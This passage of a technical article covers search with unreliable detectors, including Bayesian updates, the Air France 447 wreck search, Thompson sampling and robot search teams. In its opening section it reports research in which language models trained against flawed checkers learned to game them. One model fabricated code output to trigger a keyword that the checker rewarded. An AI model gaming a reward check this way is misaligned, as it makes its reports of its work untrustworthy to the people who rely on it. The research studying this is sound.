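−J × p² × (1 − p)² / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. The speed depends on J and not on J², because the model averages over all possible answers at each step and so leaves out the chance variation that makes a bandit player need more trials.

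They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python programming problems and reversed some of the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. The table shows the results after training, averaged over five runs:

| J | False-alarm probability | Miss probability | Problems solved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
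| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The model got better whenever J was clearly positive, barely changed at J = 0 and collapsed at J = −0.1. It improved at different speeds in the two rows with J = 0.3, so J alone doesn't determine the speed. The training was too short to show whether a model with a noisy checker eventually catches up. Part of the collapse may have happened because the training software gave zero marks to answers that exceeded the length limit.

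Other experiments fit the pattern less neatly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one, the model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of verdicts were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. In another, random marks raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct marks. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions, since it could complete more than half of them from the first part of the text.

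The checker's errors were random in all the runs in the table. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that depend on what the answer contains, which is like having a detector whose reliability differs between arms. They trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word. For such answers the detection and false-alarm probabilities are both 1, so the observed mean is 1, and no other way of answering can have a higher one.

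When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, it ended with 0.6 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 85.6 per cent with an accurate checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound reasoning and levelled off at 64.3 per cent correct.

The checker's average error rate at the start didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the right one. Accepting them on only one side caused fewer errors but worse results, probably because it pushed the model to aim consistently too high or too low. In contrast, a checker that rejected every answer in English did little lasting harm. The Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and went on improving.

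Correcting for known error rates has the same weakness here as in the doctor's case. Gupta and Joshi report that such corrections help when the checker has one error rate for all correct answers and one for all wrong answers. When the checker's errors followed the model's own typical mistakes, one such correction failed even with the true average rates, because an average doesn't show which answers the checker gets wrong.

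## How can a searcher learn about the target and the detector at once?

The searcher can keep a joint posterior over the target's location and the detector's reliability, and update both with each report. Repeated failure to find the target in one place makes that place less likely, but it also suggests that the detector is poor, and a poor detector's failure to find the target is only weak evidence that the target is elsewhere. The searcher can't always tell from the reports alone which explanation is right.

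### Two boxes and a doubtful detector

Suppose an object is in box A with probability 0.6 and in box B with probability 0.4. The detector never raises a false alarm. Its detection probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the searcher considers both values equally likely.

Write p(x, d) for the probability that the object is in box x and the detection probability is d. An object in A escapes notice with probability 1 − d, and a look in A is certain to come up empty if the object is in B. After an empty look in A, Bayes' rule therefore gives

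new p(A, d) = p(A, d) × (1 − d) / S and new p(B, d) = p(B, d) / S,

where S is the sum of the four products.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of an empty look in A | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A, detection probability 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.043 |
| In A, detection probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.386 |
| In B, detection probability 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.286 |
| In B, detection probability 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.286 |

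The first two rows add up to 0.429, the probability that the object is in A. The two rows with a detection probability of 0.9 add up to 0.329, the probability that the detector is good. If the detector can also raise false alarms, each hypothesis needs a false-alarm probability f, and an empty look in A has probability 1 − f if the object is in B.

A simpler method is to replace the unknown detection probability with a plug-in estimate, a single best guess that the searcher treats as known. The average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5. The two methods agree after one empty look in A and then move apart:

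| Empty looks in A | Object in A, joint posterior | Object in A, plug-in estimate | Detector is good, joint posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.329 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.273 | 0.314 |
| 3 | 0.354 | 0.158 | 0.324 |
| 10 | 0.207 | 0.001 | 0.396 |

With the plug-in estimate, each look in A has an even chance of finding an object that is there, so three looks all miss it with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. But the good detector misses it three times with probability 0.001 and the poor one with probability 0.729, so the correct probability is their average, 0.365. Averaging the detection probability first makes no difference for a single look, but for several looks it always overstates the evidence against A, unless the searcher knows the detection probability for certain.

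The looks lose value because each failure is evidence that the detector is poor. If the object is in A, one empty look makes the poor detector nine times as likely as the good one. A second look then has an 18 per cent chance of finding the object, compared with 50 per cent under the plug-in estimate. After three empty looks, the chance that the next one succeeds is just above 10 per cent.

The probability that the detector is good, shown in the last column, changes less than one might expect. It falls at first, then rises slowly back towards 0.5 as A becomes less likely, because empty looks in A carry no information about the detector if the object is in B.

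Updating the estimate of the detector after every look doesn't fully fix the plug-in method. Suppose the searcher keeps one probability for the box and another for the detector, and updates each correctly after the first look. The detector is then good with probability 0.329, so its average detection probability is 0.36. Using that average, a second empty look lowers the probability of A to 0.323 instead of the correct 0.381. The average is too high for a search of A because it includes the cases in which the object is in B, where an empty look at A is no evidence against the detector.

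If the searcher also looks three times in B and finds nothing, the probabilities of the boxes return to 0.6 and 0.4. But the probability that the detector is poor rises to 99.9 per cent, because the detector has missed the object three times, whichever box it is in. The plug-in searcher gets the same probabilities for the boxes but still believes that the next look has an even chance of success.

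Naval search theorists studied this problem early. In *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* (1972), Richardson and Belkin considered a sensor with an unknown sweep width, roughly the width of the strip it searches effectively, and derived posterior distributions for both the target's location and the sweep width. In the classical model of random search, a sensor with sweep width W misses a target with probability e^(−W × z), where z is the search effort per unit of area.

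Suppose W × z averages 3 for an area that has an even chance of containing the target. If the searcher knows W, the chance of missing a target there is 5 per cent, and an empty search lowers the probability that the target is there to about 5 per cent. Richardson and Belkin instead used a gamma prior for W. If the standard deviation of such a prior equals its mean, the chance of a miss is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent, and an empty search lowers the probability only to 20 per cent. According to *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans* (1975), uncertainty about W also makes the best search spread to new ground faster at first and more slowly later.

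Much of the theory still assumes that the sensor's detection probabilities are known. For example, Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, assumes that the searcher has derived them correctly from physics or estimated them reliably from repeated tests. In a search for a unique object in an unfamiliar place, there may have been no such tests.

### The search for Air France Flight 447

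On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed in the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The French air accident bureau, the BEA, calculated that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last transmitted position, an area of more than 17,000 square kilometres with an average depth of about 3,000 metres.

Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon that emits sound pulses under water. The batteries last at least 30 days, and the manufacturer expected about 40. From 10 June to 10 July, two ships towed US Navy hydrophones (underwater microphones) over the area around the planned route and a French submarine listened elsewhere, but neither search detected a beacon. In August a French ship used sonar to search an area south of the last known position that the hydrophones had not covered, and also found nothing.

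For the next attempt, oceanographers traced floating bodies and debris back to a rectangle that they believed had a 95 per cent chance of containing the wreck. Ships searched the rectangle and neighbouring areas with sonar in April and May 2010, again without success.

The BEA then asked Metron, an American company that specialises in search planning, to combine all the evidence in a map. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. The analysts drew 75,000 possible locations from a prior based on the aircraft's range, nine earlier crashes and the drift of the bodies. For every failed search, they multiplied the probability of each location by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities. This is the update from the box example, except that the analysts fixed the detection probabilities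 in advance.

For the sonar searches they assumed a detection probability of 0.9. The beacon search took more steps:

1. A hydrophone passing within 1,730 metres, measured horizontally, would hear a working beacon with probability 0.9. The acoustic calculation suggested at least that much, but the analysts set a ceiling of 0.9 because manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic.
2. Data from earlier crashes suggested that a beacon survives with probability 0.8.
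3. If the two beacons survive or fail independently, the chance of hearing at least one is 0.92.
4. If they survive or fail together, because they sit close to each other, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
5. Weights of 0.25 for independence and 0.75 for a shared fate give 0.77.

Every pass within range therefore multiplied a location's probability by 0.23, so some probability remained even after a thorough search. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, called this crucial, because searchers who ruled out the area as already covered would never have found the wreck.

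The analysts still doubted the beacons, so they produced a second map that assumed both had failed and left out the hydrophone search. The *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, which the same analysts wrote soon after the discovery, reports that all the searches together had a 58 per cent chance of finding the wreck with the beacon search included and a 29 per cent chance without it.

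The 2011 search began near the centre of the circle and skipped only the areas that sonar had already covered. On 2 April, after about a week, a robot submarine's sonar showed a field of debris, and photographs confirmed the next day that it was the aircraft. The wreck lay 3,900 metres down, about 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. The second map had given that area a high probability, and the hydrophones had passed over the wreck in June 2009.

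### Why nobody heard the beacons

According to Stone and colleagues, the recovered beacon produced no signal when the BEA connected it to a fully charged battery, which indicated that the crash had damaged it. BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) reports that the beacon's signal was not normal even with a new battery, but calls the test inconclusive because nobody could tell what state the beacon had been in just after the accident. The searchers never found the other beacon, which had come off its recorder. At a seminar for accident investigators, BEA (2012) added that some of the damage might be chemical. Other tests showed that a recorder's casing can weaken the signal in some directions.

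The beacons were therefore probably dead. They may instead have been working too weakly for the hydrophones to detect, but nobody can check because the operators listened live and did not record the raw sound.

The acoustic search also produced a false alarm. In May 2010 the French Navy reported that the submarine's recordings from the previous summer contained two signals like those of a beacon. The BEA interrupted its sonar search and sent a ship to the area. The ship covered about 300 square kilometres in five days and found nothing. The Navy's further analysis disproved both detections, and the wreck turned out to be 40 nautical miles away. Nobody had tried the submarine's equipment on this kind of beacon before the search began, so, as with the hydrophones' silence, it was unclear how far to trust its detections.

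### What a joint posterior would have changed

Stone and colleagues concluded that a joint distribution over beacon failure and the wreck's location would have been "a better way" to handle their doubts. Stone (2014) explained in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that the joint distribution would have given the BEA one map instead of two, along with a probability that the beacons had failed.

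A rough version of this calculation is possible with the published figures. In the BEA's reconstruction, a hydrophone passed about 2,350 metres from the beacon on 22 June and about 2,000 metres away on 23 June. The hydrophone was some 1,700 metres higher than the wreck, so the horizontal distances were about 1,600 and 1,050 metres, both within the assumed range. Multiplying by 0.23 for each pass would cut the probability of the true location to about 5 per cent of its earlier value, before rescaling.

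Multiplying in this way treats the two passes as separate chances to hear the beacons, but beacons destroyed in the crash would be silent both times. If each beacon's survival is instead settled once, and only the hydrophone's 10 per cent chance of a miss applies afresh on each pass, the chance of two silent passes over the wreck is 0.21 when the beacons survive or fail together and 0.04 when they do so independently. Weighted as before, that gives 0.17, about three times the figure from multiplying. The plug-in searcher makes the same error by counting every empty look in box A as fresh evidence.

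The analysts had avoided this problem in another part of the same study. Aircraft and ships had found no debris for almost six days after the crash, which seemed so unlikely that the analysts assigned a 0.7 probability that the whole surface search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. They multiplied each location's probability by 0.7 + 0.3 × q, where q is the chance that an effective search would have missed debris from that location on every flight. The factor could not fall below 0.7, however many flights passed overhead. The beacon search needed a formula of this kind, with the probability that the beacons were dead in place of the 0.7.

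The joint calculation also updates the probability that both beacons were dead. Before the search, the analysts' assumptions put it at 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.16. All the searches together had a 42 per cent chance of failing, or 71 per cent if the beacons were dead. By Bayes' rule, the failures raised the probability of dead beacons to about 0.16 × 0.71/0.42, or 0.27. The exact figure would be slightly lower, because the 42 per cent also treats repeated passes as separate chances. Even after two years without a find, it was still more likely that at least one beacon had worked, so the BEA could reasonably want a map that allowed for both possibilities.

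### What one detector's reports can reveal

A joint posterior makes the best use of the reports, but it can't add information to them. Whether unlimited reports from a single detector would reveal its reliability depends on where the searcher points it.

A searcher who looks only once at each of many places can't tell how common targets are from how often the detector finds them. Suppose the detector never raises false alarms and reports a target in 40 per cent of the places. Targets might be in half of the places with a detection probability of 0.8, or in 80 per cent of them with a detection probability of 0.5. The searcher can estimate only the product of the two numbers. Ecologists meet this problem when they survey sites for a species, because they can easily overlook an animal that is there. They usually solve it by visiting each site several times while its occupancy stays the same.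 In the example, a searcher who visited each place twice would detect a target both times at 32 per cent of places in the first case and 20 per cent in the second.

Repeating visits at a few sites can be enough to learn about both the target and the detector. In simulations from *Evaluating multi-season occupancy models with autocorrelation fitted to heterogeneous datasets* (2025), single visits identified the target's presence and the detector's reliability only under strict assumptions. Repeating visits at 10 per cent of the sites removed the need for those assumptions.

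Repeated visits help only if the target stays put. *N$_c$-mixture occupancy model* (2023) considers sites where the number of animals present varies between visits. If the numbers on different visits are unrelated, the data again determine only the average number of animals multiplied by the chance of detecting each one. An average of four birds, each with a 10 per cent chance of being detected, produces the same pattern of records as an average of two birds, each with a 20 per cent chance.

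It also matters whether the detector works equally well everywhere. Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, compare two landscapes. In one, birds occupy half of the sites and every visit to an occupied site detects them with probability 0.8. In the other, they occupy 80 per cent of the sites, but the detection probability varies and is usually close to 0 or 1, depending on whether a bird's territory is centred near the recorder or only touches the edge of its range. Their settings imply these shares of sites:

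| Detections in two visits | Half of sites occupied, constant detection | 80 per cent occupied, varying detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 per cent | 51 per cent |
| One | 16 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Two | 32 per cent | 31 per cent |

A standard model that assumes a constant detection probability estimates that birds occupy 52 per cent of the sites in the second landscape. With ten visits, the two landscapes can be told apart, because about 17 per cent of sites in the second have between one and three detections, and almost none in the first do. But the standard model's estimate rises only to 64 per cent. About a sixth of all sites contain birds that went undetected on every visit, and the model counts almost all of these sites as empty.

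False alarms add a third unknown. If errors are independent from one look to the next, two looks at each place provide two independent numbers, which are too few to estimate three unknowns. Three looks provide three numbers, but one ambiguity remains. A camera with a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.2, flown over areas of which a tenth contain people, produces the same pattern of reports as a camera with the two probabilities swapped, flown over areas of which nine tenths contain people. To tell these cases apart, the searcher has to know that J is positive or look at a place whose contents are known.

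A searcher can estimate the false-alarm probability directly by flying over places known to be empty. If the software reports a person on 12 of 60 flights over the empty car park, that probability is about 0.2. These flights don't measure how often the detector misses people, because even a camera that never reported anything would produce no false alarms.

Confirmed finds are evidence about the detection probability, provided the searcher counts the misses that came before them. In the box example, a find on the first look in the right box raises the probability that the detector is good from 0.5 to 0.9. A find on the second look in that box leaves it at 0.5, and a find on the third lowers it to 0.1. Earlier looks in the other box don't affect these probabilities.

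Targets found by the detector itself overrepresent the places where it works well. This is why the standard model in the bird example overestimates detection and underestimates occupancy. Using targets found by other means avoids this bias.

### "Not here" or "cannot see"

The hardest case is a search that finds nothing anywhere. In the box example, the searcher could blame the detector because the object had to be in A or B. Suppose instead that the hiker has an even chance of being in a valley, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that the camera can't see through the trees there at all. If it can, it detects a hiker who is there on 90 per cent of passes.

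One empty pass lowers the probability that the hiker is in the valley from 0.5 to 0.22, and three lower it to 0.17, where it levels off. The remaining possibilities are that the hiker is elsewhere, with a prior probability of 0.5, or in the valley under trees that the camera can't see through, with a prior probability of 0.1. Both make an empty pass certain, so further passes can't distinguish between them, and the odds stay at the prior ratio of five to one. If the team had started with a 50 per cent chance that the trees block the camera, the probability would have levelled off at one third.

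Welsh raised this as a general concern about Bayesian analysis. An informative prior lets an analyst fit a model whose unknowns the data can't identify, perhaps without noticing that the posterior is little more than the prior. For Flight 447, the prior was the 0.8 chance that a beacon survives a crash. If the beacons were dead, no amount of listening in the right place could have corrected that figure.

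A test target can help the team tell whether the hiker is absent or the camera can't detect people under the trees. Suppose the team has made many passes without a detection and then asks a volunteer to stand under the trees. If the camera detects the volunteer, the hiker is almost certainly not in the valley. If it doesn't, the probability that the hiker is there rises from 0.17 to 0.42.

The test target has to be hard to detect for the same reasons as the real one. In the search for Flight 447, the sonar picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, which was good evidence that it would also have picked up a field of wreckage. The hydrophones also passed tests at sea, but those tests could only show that they would detect a working beacon.

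## How good is Thompson sampling as a rule for finding a hidden object?

When a single object stays put and the detector never raises a false alarm, Thompson sampling is worse than Blackwell's rule, a simple formula that gives the optimal search and is no harder to apply. Thompson sampling becomes useful when a search is too complicated to plan exactly, when several searchers act without a coordinator, or when knowledge gained in one search helps in the next.

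### Blackwell's rule

Suppose an object is in one of several boxes. For each box, the searcher knows the current probability p that the object is there, the detection probability q and the time t that a look takes. After every empty look the searcher updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Blackwell's rule is to look next in the box with the highest value of

p × q / t.

*Fast or Slow* (Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin, 2018) traces the rule to notes on dynamic programming by the mathematician David Blackwell. The rule minimises the expected time to find the object. If all looks take equally long, it also maximises the chance of finding the object within any given number of looks, as two researchers proved in 1967 and 1968.

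The rule is optimal because the value of every look is fixed before the search begins. The nth look in a box succeeds only if the object is there, the first n − 1 looks missed it and this one doesn't. At the start of the search, the probability of this is

p₀ × (1 − q)^(n − 1) × q,

where p₀ is the prior probability of the box. Looks in other boxes don't change this number.

The chance of finding the object within ten looks is the sum of the values of those ten looks, so the searcher wants the ten highest values. Within a box, each look is worth less than the one before, so the searcher never has to make a worse look to reach a better one. The best eleven looks are the best ten plus the next highest, so a searcher who always takes the highest remaining value has the best possible chance of finding the object within any number of looks.

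Looks may take different amounts of time. If two consecutive looks have values v and w and take times s and t, swapping them delays the first by t, which adds v × t to the expected search time, and brings the second forward by s, which subtracts w × s. The swap helps only if w/t is greater than v/s, so the look with the higher value per unit of time should come first. Clarkson and colleagues describe the search as a bandit problem in which each box is an arm with known, falling rewards. In this description, Blackwell's formula is the Gittins index of the box.

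The best order stays the same if the object might be in none of the boxes, but the searcher must also decide when to give up.

### Sampling a box instead

Under Thompson sampling, the searcher draws a box at random, according to the current probabilities that each box holds the object, and looks there. The searcher does not consider the detection probability or the time a look takes when making this choice.

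Suppose the object is in box A with probability 0.6 and in box B with probability 0.4. The detection probability is 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B, and all looks take equally long. A look in A succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and a look in B with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so Blackwell's rule starts with B. Thompson sampling starts with A 60 per cent of the time, so its first look succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.216.

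| | Blackwell's rule | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Found within 1 look | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Found within 2 looks | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Found within 3 looks | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Found within 5 looks | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Average number of looks | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The gap narrows because the searcher keeps updating the probabilities. One empty look in B lowers the probability that the object is there from 0.4 to 0.06, and both rules then nearly always choose A. The early looks matter most when time is short, as in a search for a missing hiker.

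Thompson sampling does worse when some looks take longer than others. If a look in A took ten hours and a look in B took one, the searcher would still start with A in 60 per cent of searches, spending ten hours for a 12 per cent chance of finding the object when one hour in B would give a 36 per cent chance.

### When the detection probability is uncertain

Blackwell's rule assumes that the searcher knows each detection probability. Hall (1976), in *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, treated the chance of missing the object on each look as random, with a known distribution. Assuming that these chances were independent between boxes, Hall found conditions under which a rule of the same kind still minimises the expected cost of the search. Hall (1977), in *Strongly Optimal Policies in Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, allowed the chances for different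 boxes to depend on each other. Always choosing the look most likely to succeed next still gives the best chance of finding the object within a fixed number of looks, provided that the chances of a miss change in a consistent direction.

In the simplest case, the detection probability is fixed but unknown. The value of the nth look in a box is then p₀ times the average of (1 − d)^(n − 1) × d over the possible detection probabilities d. This value falls with every look, so the argument for taking the highest values first still holds.

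Suppose the detection probability in box A is either 0.9 or 0.1, with even odds, and in box B it is known to be 0.5. The prior probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.4. The values of the looks are:

| | Box A, correct average | Box A, plug-in estimate of 0.5 | Box B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Second look | 0.054 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Third look | 0.027 | 0.075 | 0.050 |

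With three looks, the best plan is to look once in A and twice in B, which finds the object with probability 0.6. A searcher who uses the plug-in estimate makes the third look in A and succeeds with probability 0.554.

Thompson sampling doesn't improve on this. Each hypothesis now includes a detection probability as well as a box, but the best action is to look in the drawn box whatever that probability is. The searcher also gains nothing by looking just to learn about the detector. Exploration helps only when different reports would lead to different actions, and here the only report that doesn't end the search is "nothing", so the searcher can write down the whole sequence of looks before starting.

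### Searches too large to plan

Small changes to the problem can make it much harder. Clarkson and colleagues let the searcher choose between a fast and a slow way to look in each box, such as a dog and a metal detector. Suppose the fast look takes one hour and finds an object half the time, and the slow look takes two hours and finds it 90 per cent of the time. A searcher who knew that the object was in the box would always look fast, since this takes two hours on average, compared with 2.2 for slow looks. But two fast looks find the object only 75 per cent of the time, so a searcher with just two hours for that box should use the slow look. In general the best choice depends on the other boxes, and there is no simple formula for it, but Clarkson and colleagues found approximate rules that came close to the optimum in their tests.

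Travel time also complicates the search. Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor*, study a robot with a fixed time budget, known miss probabilities and no false alarms. The robot must choose which places to visit, in what order, and how many times to look at each. They prove that it never needs to return to a place, so the best order is the shortest route through the chosen places. Finding the best plan is still NP-hard, even if all the places lie along one road and the detector never misses, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. For places along one road, their algorithm finds the exact answer in time that grows with the square of the budget, so moderate cases are solvable.

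Researchers have compared Thompson sampling with a nearly optimal plan in the search for the source of a smell. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues, 2022) simulates an insect on a grid of 81 by 41 points. At each step the insect moves to a neighbouring point and either smells something or doesn't. The wind breaks the smell into patches, so the insect often smells nothing even downwind of the source. It starts searching after the first detection and keeps a probability for each possible location of the source.

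Heinonen and colleagues spent a large amount of computation on a near-optimal plan and compared it with four simpler rules:

- Thompson sampling: the insect draws a location and moves towards it for a set number of steps, the persistence time, before drawing again.
- Infotaxis: the insect takes the step that it expects to reveal most about the source's location.
- Space-aware infotaxis: the insect also takes its distance from the likely locations into account.
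- QMDP: the insect moves as if it were about to learn where the source is, so it sees no reason to explore.

Thompson sampling worked best with a persistence time longer than one step, for the same reason that the walker in the row of positions did better when it kept one hypothesis for a whole attempt.

In the first test the insect knew exactly how likely it was to smell something at each distance and direction from the source. In two others its model was wrong. The air was more turbulent than the insect assumed, with twice the mixing and half the wind, or less turbulent, with half the mixing and twice the wind. The table shows the average number of steps beyond the minimum of 49, with a persistence time of 10 for Thompson sampling:

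| Rule | Correct model | More turbulent than assumed | Less turbulent than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal plan | 39 | 349 | 91 |
| Space-aware infotaxis | 44 | 179 | 80 |
| Infotaxis | 76 | 175 | 120 |
| Thompson sampling | 77 | 262 | 105 |
| QMDP | 98 | 1,852 | 231 |

With the correct model, Thompson sampling needed about twice as many extra steps as the near-optimal plan. It came close to the plan when the source was ten times weaker and detections were rare. When the air was more turbulent than assumed, the near-optimal plan failed to reach the source within 10,000 steps in 2.6 per cent of runs, while Thompson sampling and space-aware infotaxis never failed. Space-aware infotaxis was faster than Thompson sampling in all three tests.

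The insect updated only its estimate of the source's location and never corrected its wrong model of how reliable its sense of smell was. These tests therefore measure only how well each rule tolerates a mistake about the detector.

### Several searchers without a coordinator

Searchers who share the same information and follow the same rule without randomness all go to the same place. Suppose four drones are looking for a hiker in ten areas, with nearly equal probabilities and one area slightly ahead. The detection probability is 0.9. If all four use Blackwell's rule without coordinating, they all search the leading area, and the chance of finding the hiker is about 0.10. A coordinator who sends them to four different areas raises the chance to 0.36. If each drone instead draws an area at random from the shared probabilities, the chance is 0.31, which is most of what a coordinator achieves,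 and the drones don't need to exchange messages about who goes where.

*Multi-Agent Active Search using Realistic Depth-Aware Noise Model* (Ghods, Durkin and Schneider, 2020) uses this idea in a method called NATS (Noise-Aware Thompson Sampling). Each robot photographs part of the terrain, and software scores how likely each visible spot is to contain a target. The robots share these results when they can. To choose its next view, a robot draws a complete map of the targets from its posterior, then picks the view that it expects to bring its own estimate closest to that map. This corrects the weakness in the box example because the robot accounts for how clearly it would see from each position.

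In a simulation on a 16 by 16 grid, each view covered 12 points, and the noise in the scores increased with distance. Over 40 random trials, a team of four robots using NATS found all the targets with fewer views than robots that chose views at random or searched the grid point by point. NATS also beat a rule that chose the most informative view. With five targets, adding robots that used that rule did not shorten the search, because they all chose the same view. With NATS, search time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots, up to about six. Another information-seeking method, designed for a single target, matched NATS with one target but fell far behind with five.

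NATS treats the detector's reliability as known. Ghods and colleagues checked their noise model on about 100 images from a video-game environment. The software's confidence fell with distance, as the model assumed. The robots did not revise the model while searching.

Banerjee, Ghods and Schneider (2022), in *Multi-Agent Active Search using Detection and Location Uncertainty*, added a second kind of error. A robot may detect a real target but misjudge its distance and put it in the wrong cell. Two robots that see the same person from different sides may then report two people. Their method, UnIK, spreads each detection over the cells where the target could be. The sizes of both errors are again set in advance.

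Banerjee and colleagues tested updating methods and ways of choosing views separately, with 50 trials for each comparison on a 16 by 16 grid. To compare updating methods, they had a single robot take the same random views for each one. UnIK needed fewer views to find all the targets than the updating method from NATS, which ignores distance errors. A method that modelled only distance errors never found all the targets within 500 views if there were more than five targets. To compare ways of choosing views, they used UnIK for all the updating. Robots that chose by Thompson sampling needed fewer views than robots that chose at random, and the gap grew with the number of targets.

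These experiments are good evidence that random draws prevent duplicated effort. But neither study compared its method with a centrally planned search, so they don't show how much a team loses by having no coordinator. Doing better than random views is also a fairly weak test.

### Searching the same places repeatedly

Exploration becomes valuable again if a searcher returns to the same places for new targets. Suppose a new hiker goes missing each week, equally likely to be in either of two valleys, and a rescue team has time for one flight. In the first valley, the detection probability is 0.9 with probability 0.3 and 0.2 otherwise, an average of 0.41. In the second, it is known to be 0.5. Blackwell's rule sends the team to the second valley every week, so the team never learns about the first. If the detection probability in the first valley is 0.9, the team finds an average of 25 hikers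 in a hundred, when it could have found 45 by always searching there.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap, provided the team draws only the detection probability. The team then flies to the first valley in 30 per cent of weeks at first, and soon learns from its results which valley is better. If it also drew the hiker's location, it would fly to each valley half the time forever. The location changes every week, so the team should average over it and draw only the detection probability, which stays the same.

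*Adaptive Policies for Perimeter Surveillance Problems* (Grant, Leslie and colleagues, 2019) applies Thompson sampling to watching a border. The border is divided into cells, and each searcher patrols a stretch of neighbouring cells. The longer the stretch, the lower the chance of detecting a crossing in each cell. Each cell has an unknown average rate of crossings, and the controller sees only the crossings that searchers detect. In each round, the controller draws a rate for every cell from its posterior and chooses the assignment of searchers that would detect the most crossings on average at those rates.

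Grant and colleagues ran four tests with 15 to 50 cells and 3 to 10 searchers, each using 250 simulated datasets of 2,000 rounds. The controller knew the detection probabilities. Both Thompson sampling and a UCB rule did far better than a greedy controller. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret when its prior was wide and centred close to the true rates, but when the prior mean was too low, its results varied widely and were often poor. They suggest that a few early observations can dominate such a prior, after which the controller behaves almost greedily. The UCB rule needs an upper limit on the rates, but it still worked well when that limit was far too low.

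Grant and colleagues also analysed the case of unknown detection probabilities. As in the wildlife surveys, the controller can then estimate only a product from the reports, here the crossing rate times the detection probability. This is enough to choose an assignment if the controller knows how detection declines as a stretch gets longer, but not to work out how many crossings go undetected. Grant and colleagues proved that the regret of a UCB rule based on these products grows only logarithmically, but they didn't test Thompson sampling in this case.

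### False alarms

Blackwell's rule assumes that a find ends the search. If the detector can raise false alarms, the searcher has to decide whether to believe a report or check it, and the value of a look depends on the reports from earlier looks.

Suppose a target is equally likely to be in any of 100 cells, and the searcher looks again at any cell that raises an alarm. The number of consecutive alarms needed before the searcher is at least 90 per cent sure depends on the detector:

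| Detection probability | False-alarm probability | Probability after one alarm | Alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 7 |

Thompson sampling is slow to recheck an alarm when there are many cells. With the middle detector, a searcher who draws a cell at random after an alarm has only about a 7 per cent chance of returning to the suspicious one, so it takes about 13 looks to get back to it. A searcher who looks where the target is most likely to be goes straight back. The delay matters even more if the target moves.

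Zhang, Liang and Liu (2026), in *Mobile Target Search with Imperfect Perception*, studied a target that moves to avoid its searchers, with known error rates. The searchers try to predict where the target will go and choose moves that are expected to reduce uncertainty, rather than using Thompson sampling. In simulations with three searchers on a 10 by 10 grid, a search counted as successful when the searchers were at least about 92 per cent sure of one cell and no more than about 8 per cent sure of any other.

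The searchers succeeded with the first two detectors in the table but failed within 300 steps with the third, although its discrimination J is still 0.4. Adding searchers helped. With the middle detector, two searchers often failed where three succeeded. In one run with that detector, the searchers' best guess matched the target's position from about step 30, but they weren't yet sure enough to stop. The target then went out of view, and the probabilities spread across the grid again. The searchers became sure enough of its position only at step 82.

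The same method also worked with a false-alarm probability of 0.3 on a grid of 25 cells, where the target had less room to escape. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on the error rates, searchers are sure to find the target eventually if their chance of covering its current position always stays above some fixed positive value. This holds even if the searchers' moves aren't optimal.

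## Can it find a target while learning how often the answers are false?

Thompson sampling can do this in simulations, even when most of the answers are false. Glimsdal and Granmo (2019), in *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments*, combined it with a joint posterior over a target's position on a line and the share of answers that are true. Their searcher lost no more when 85 per cent of the answers were false than when 85 per cent were true. But if most answers are true, rules that use the same kind of posterior without random draws usually lose less. Glimsdal and Granmo left open whether their method always finds the target.

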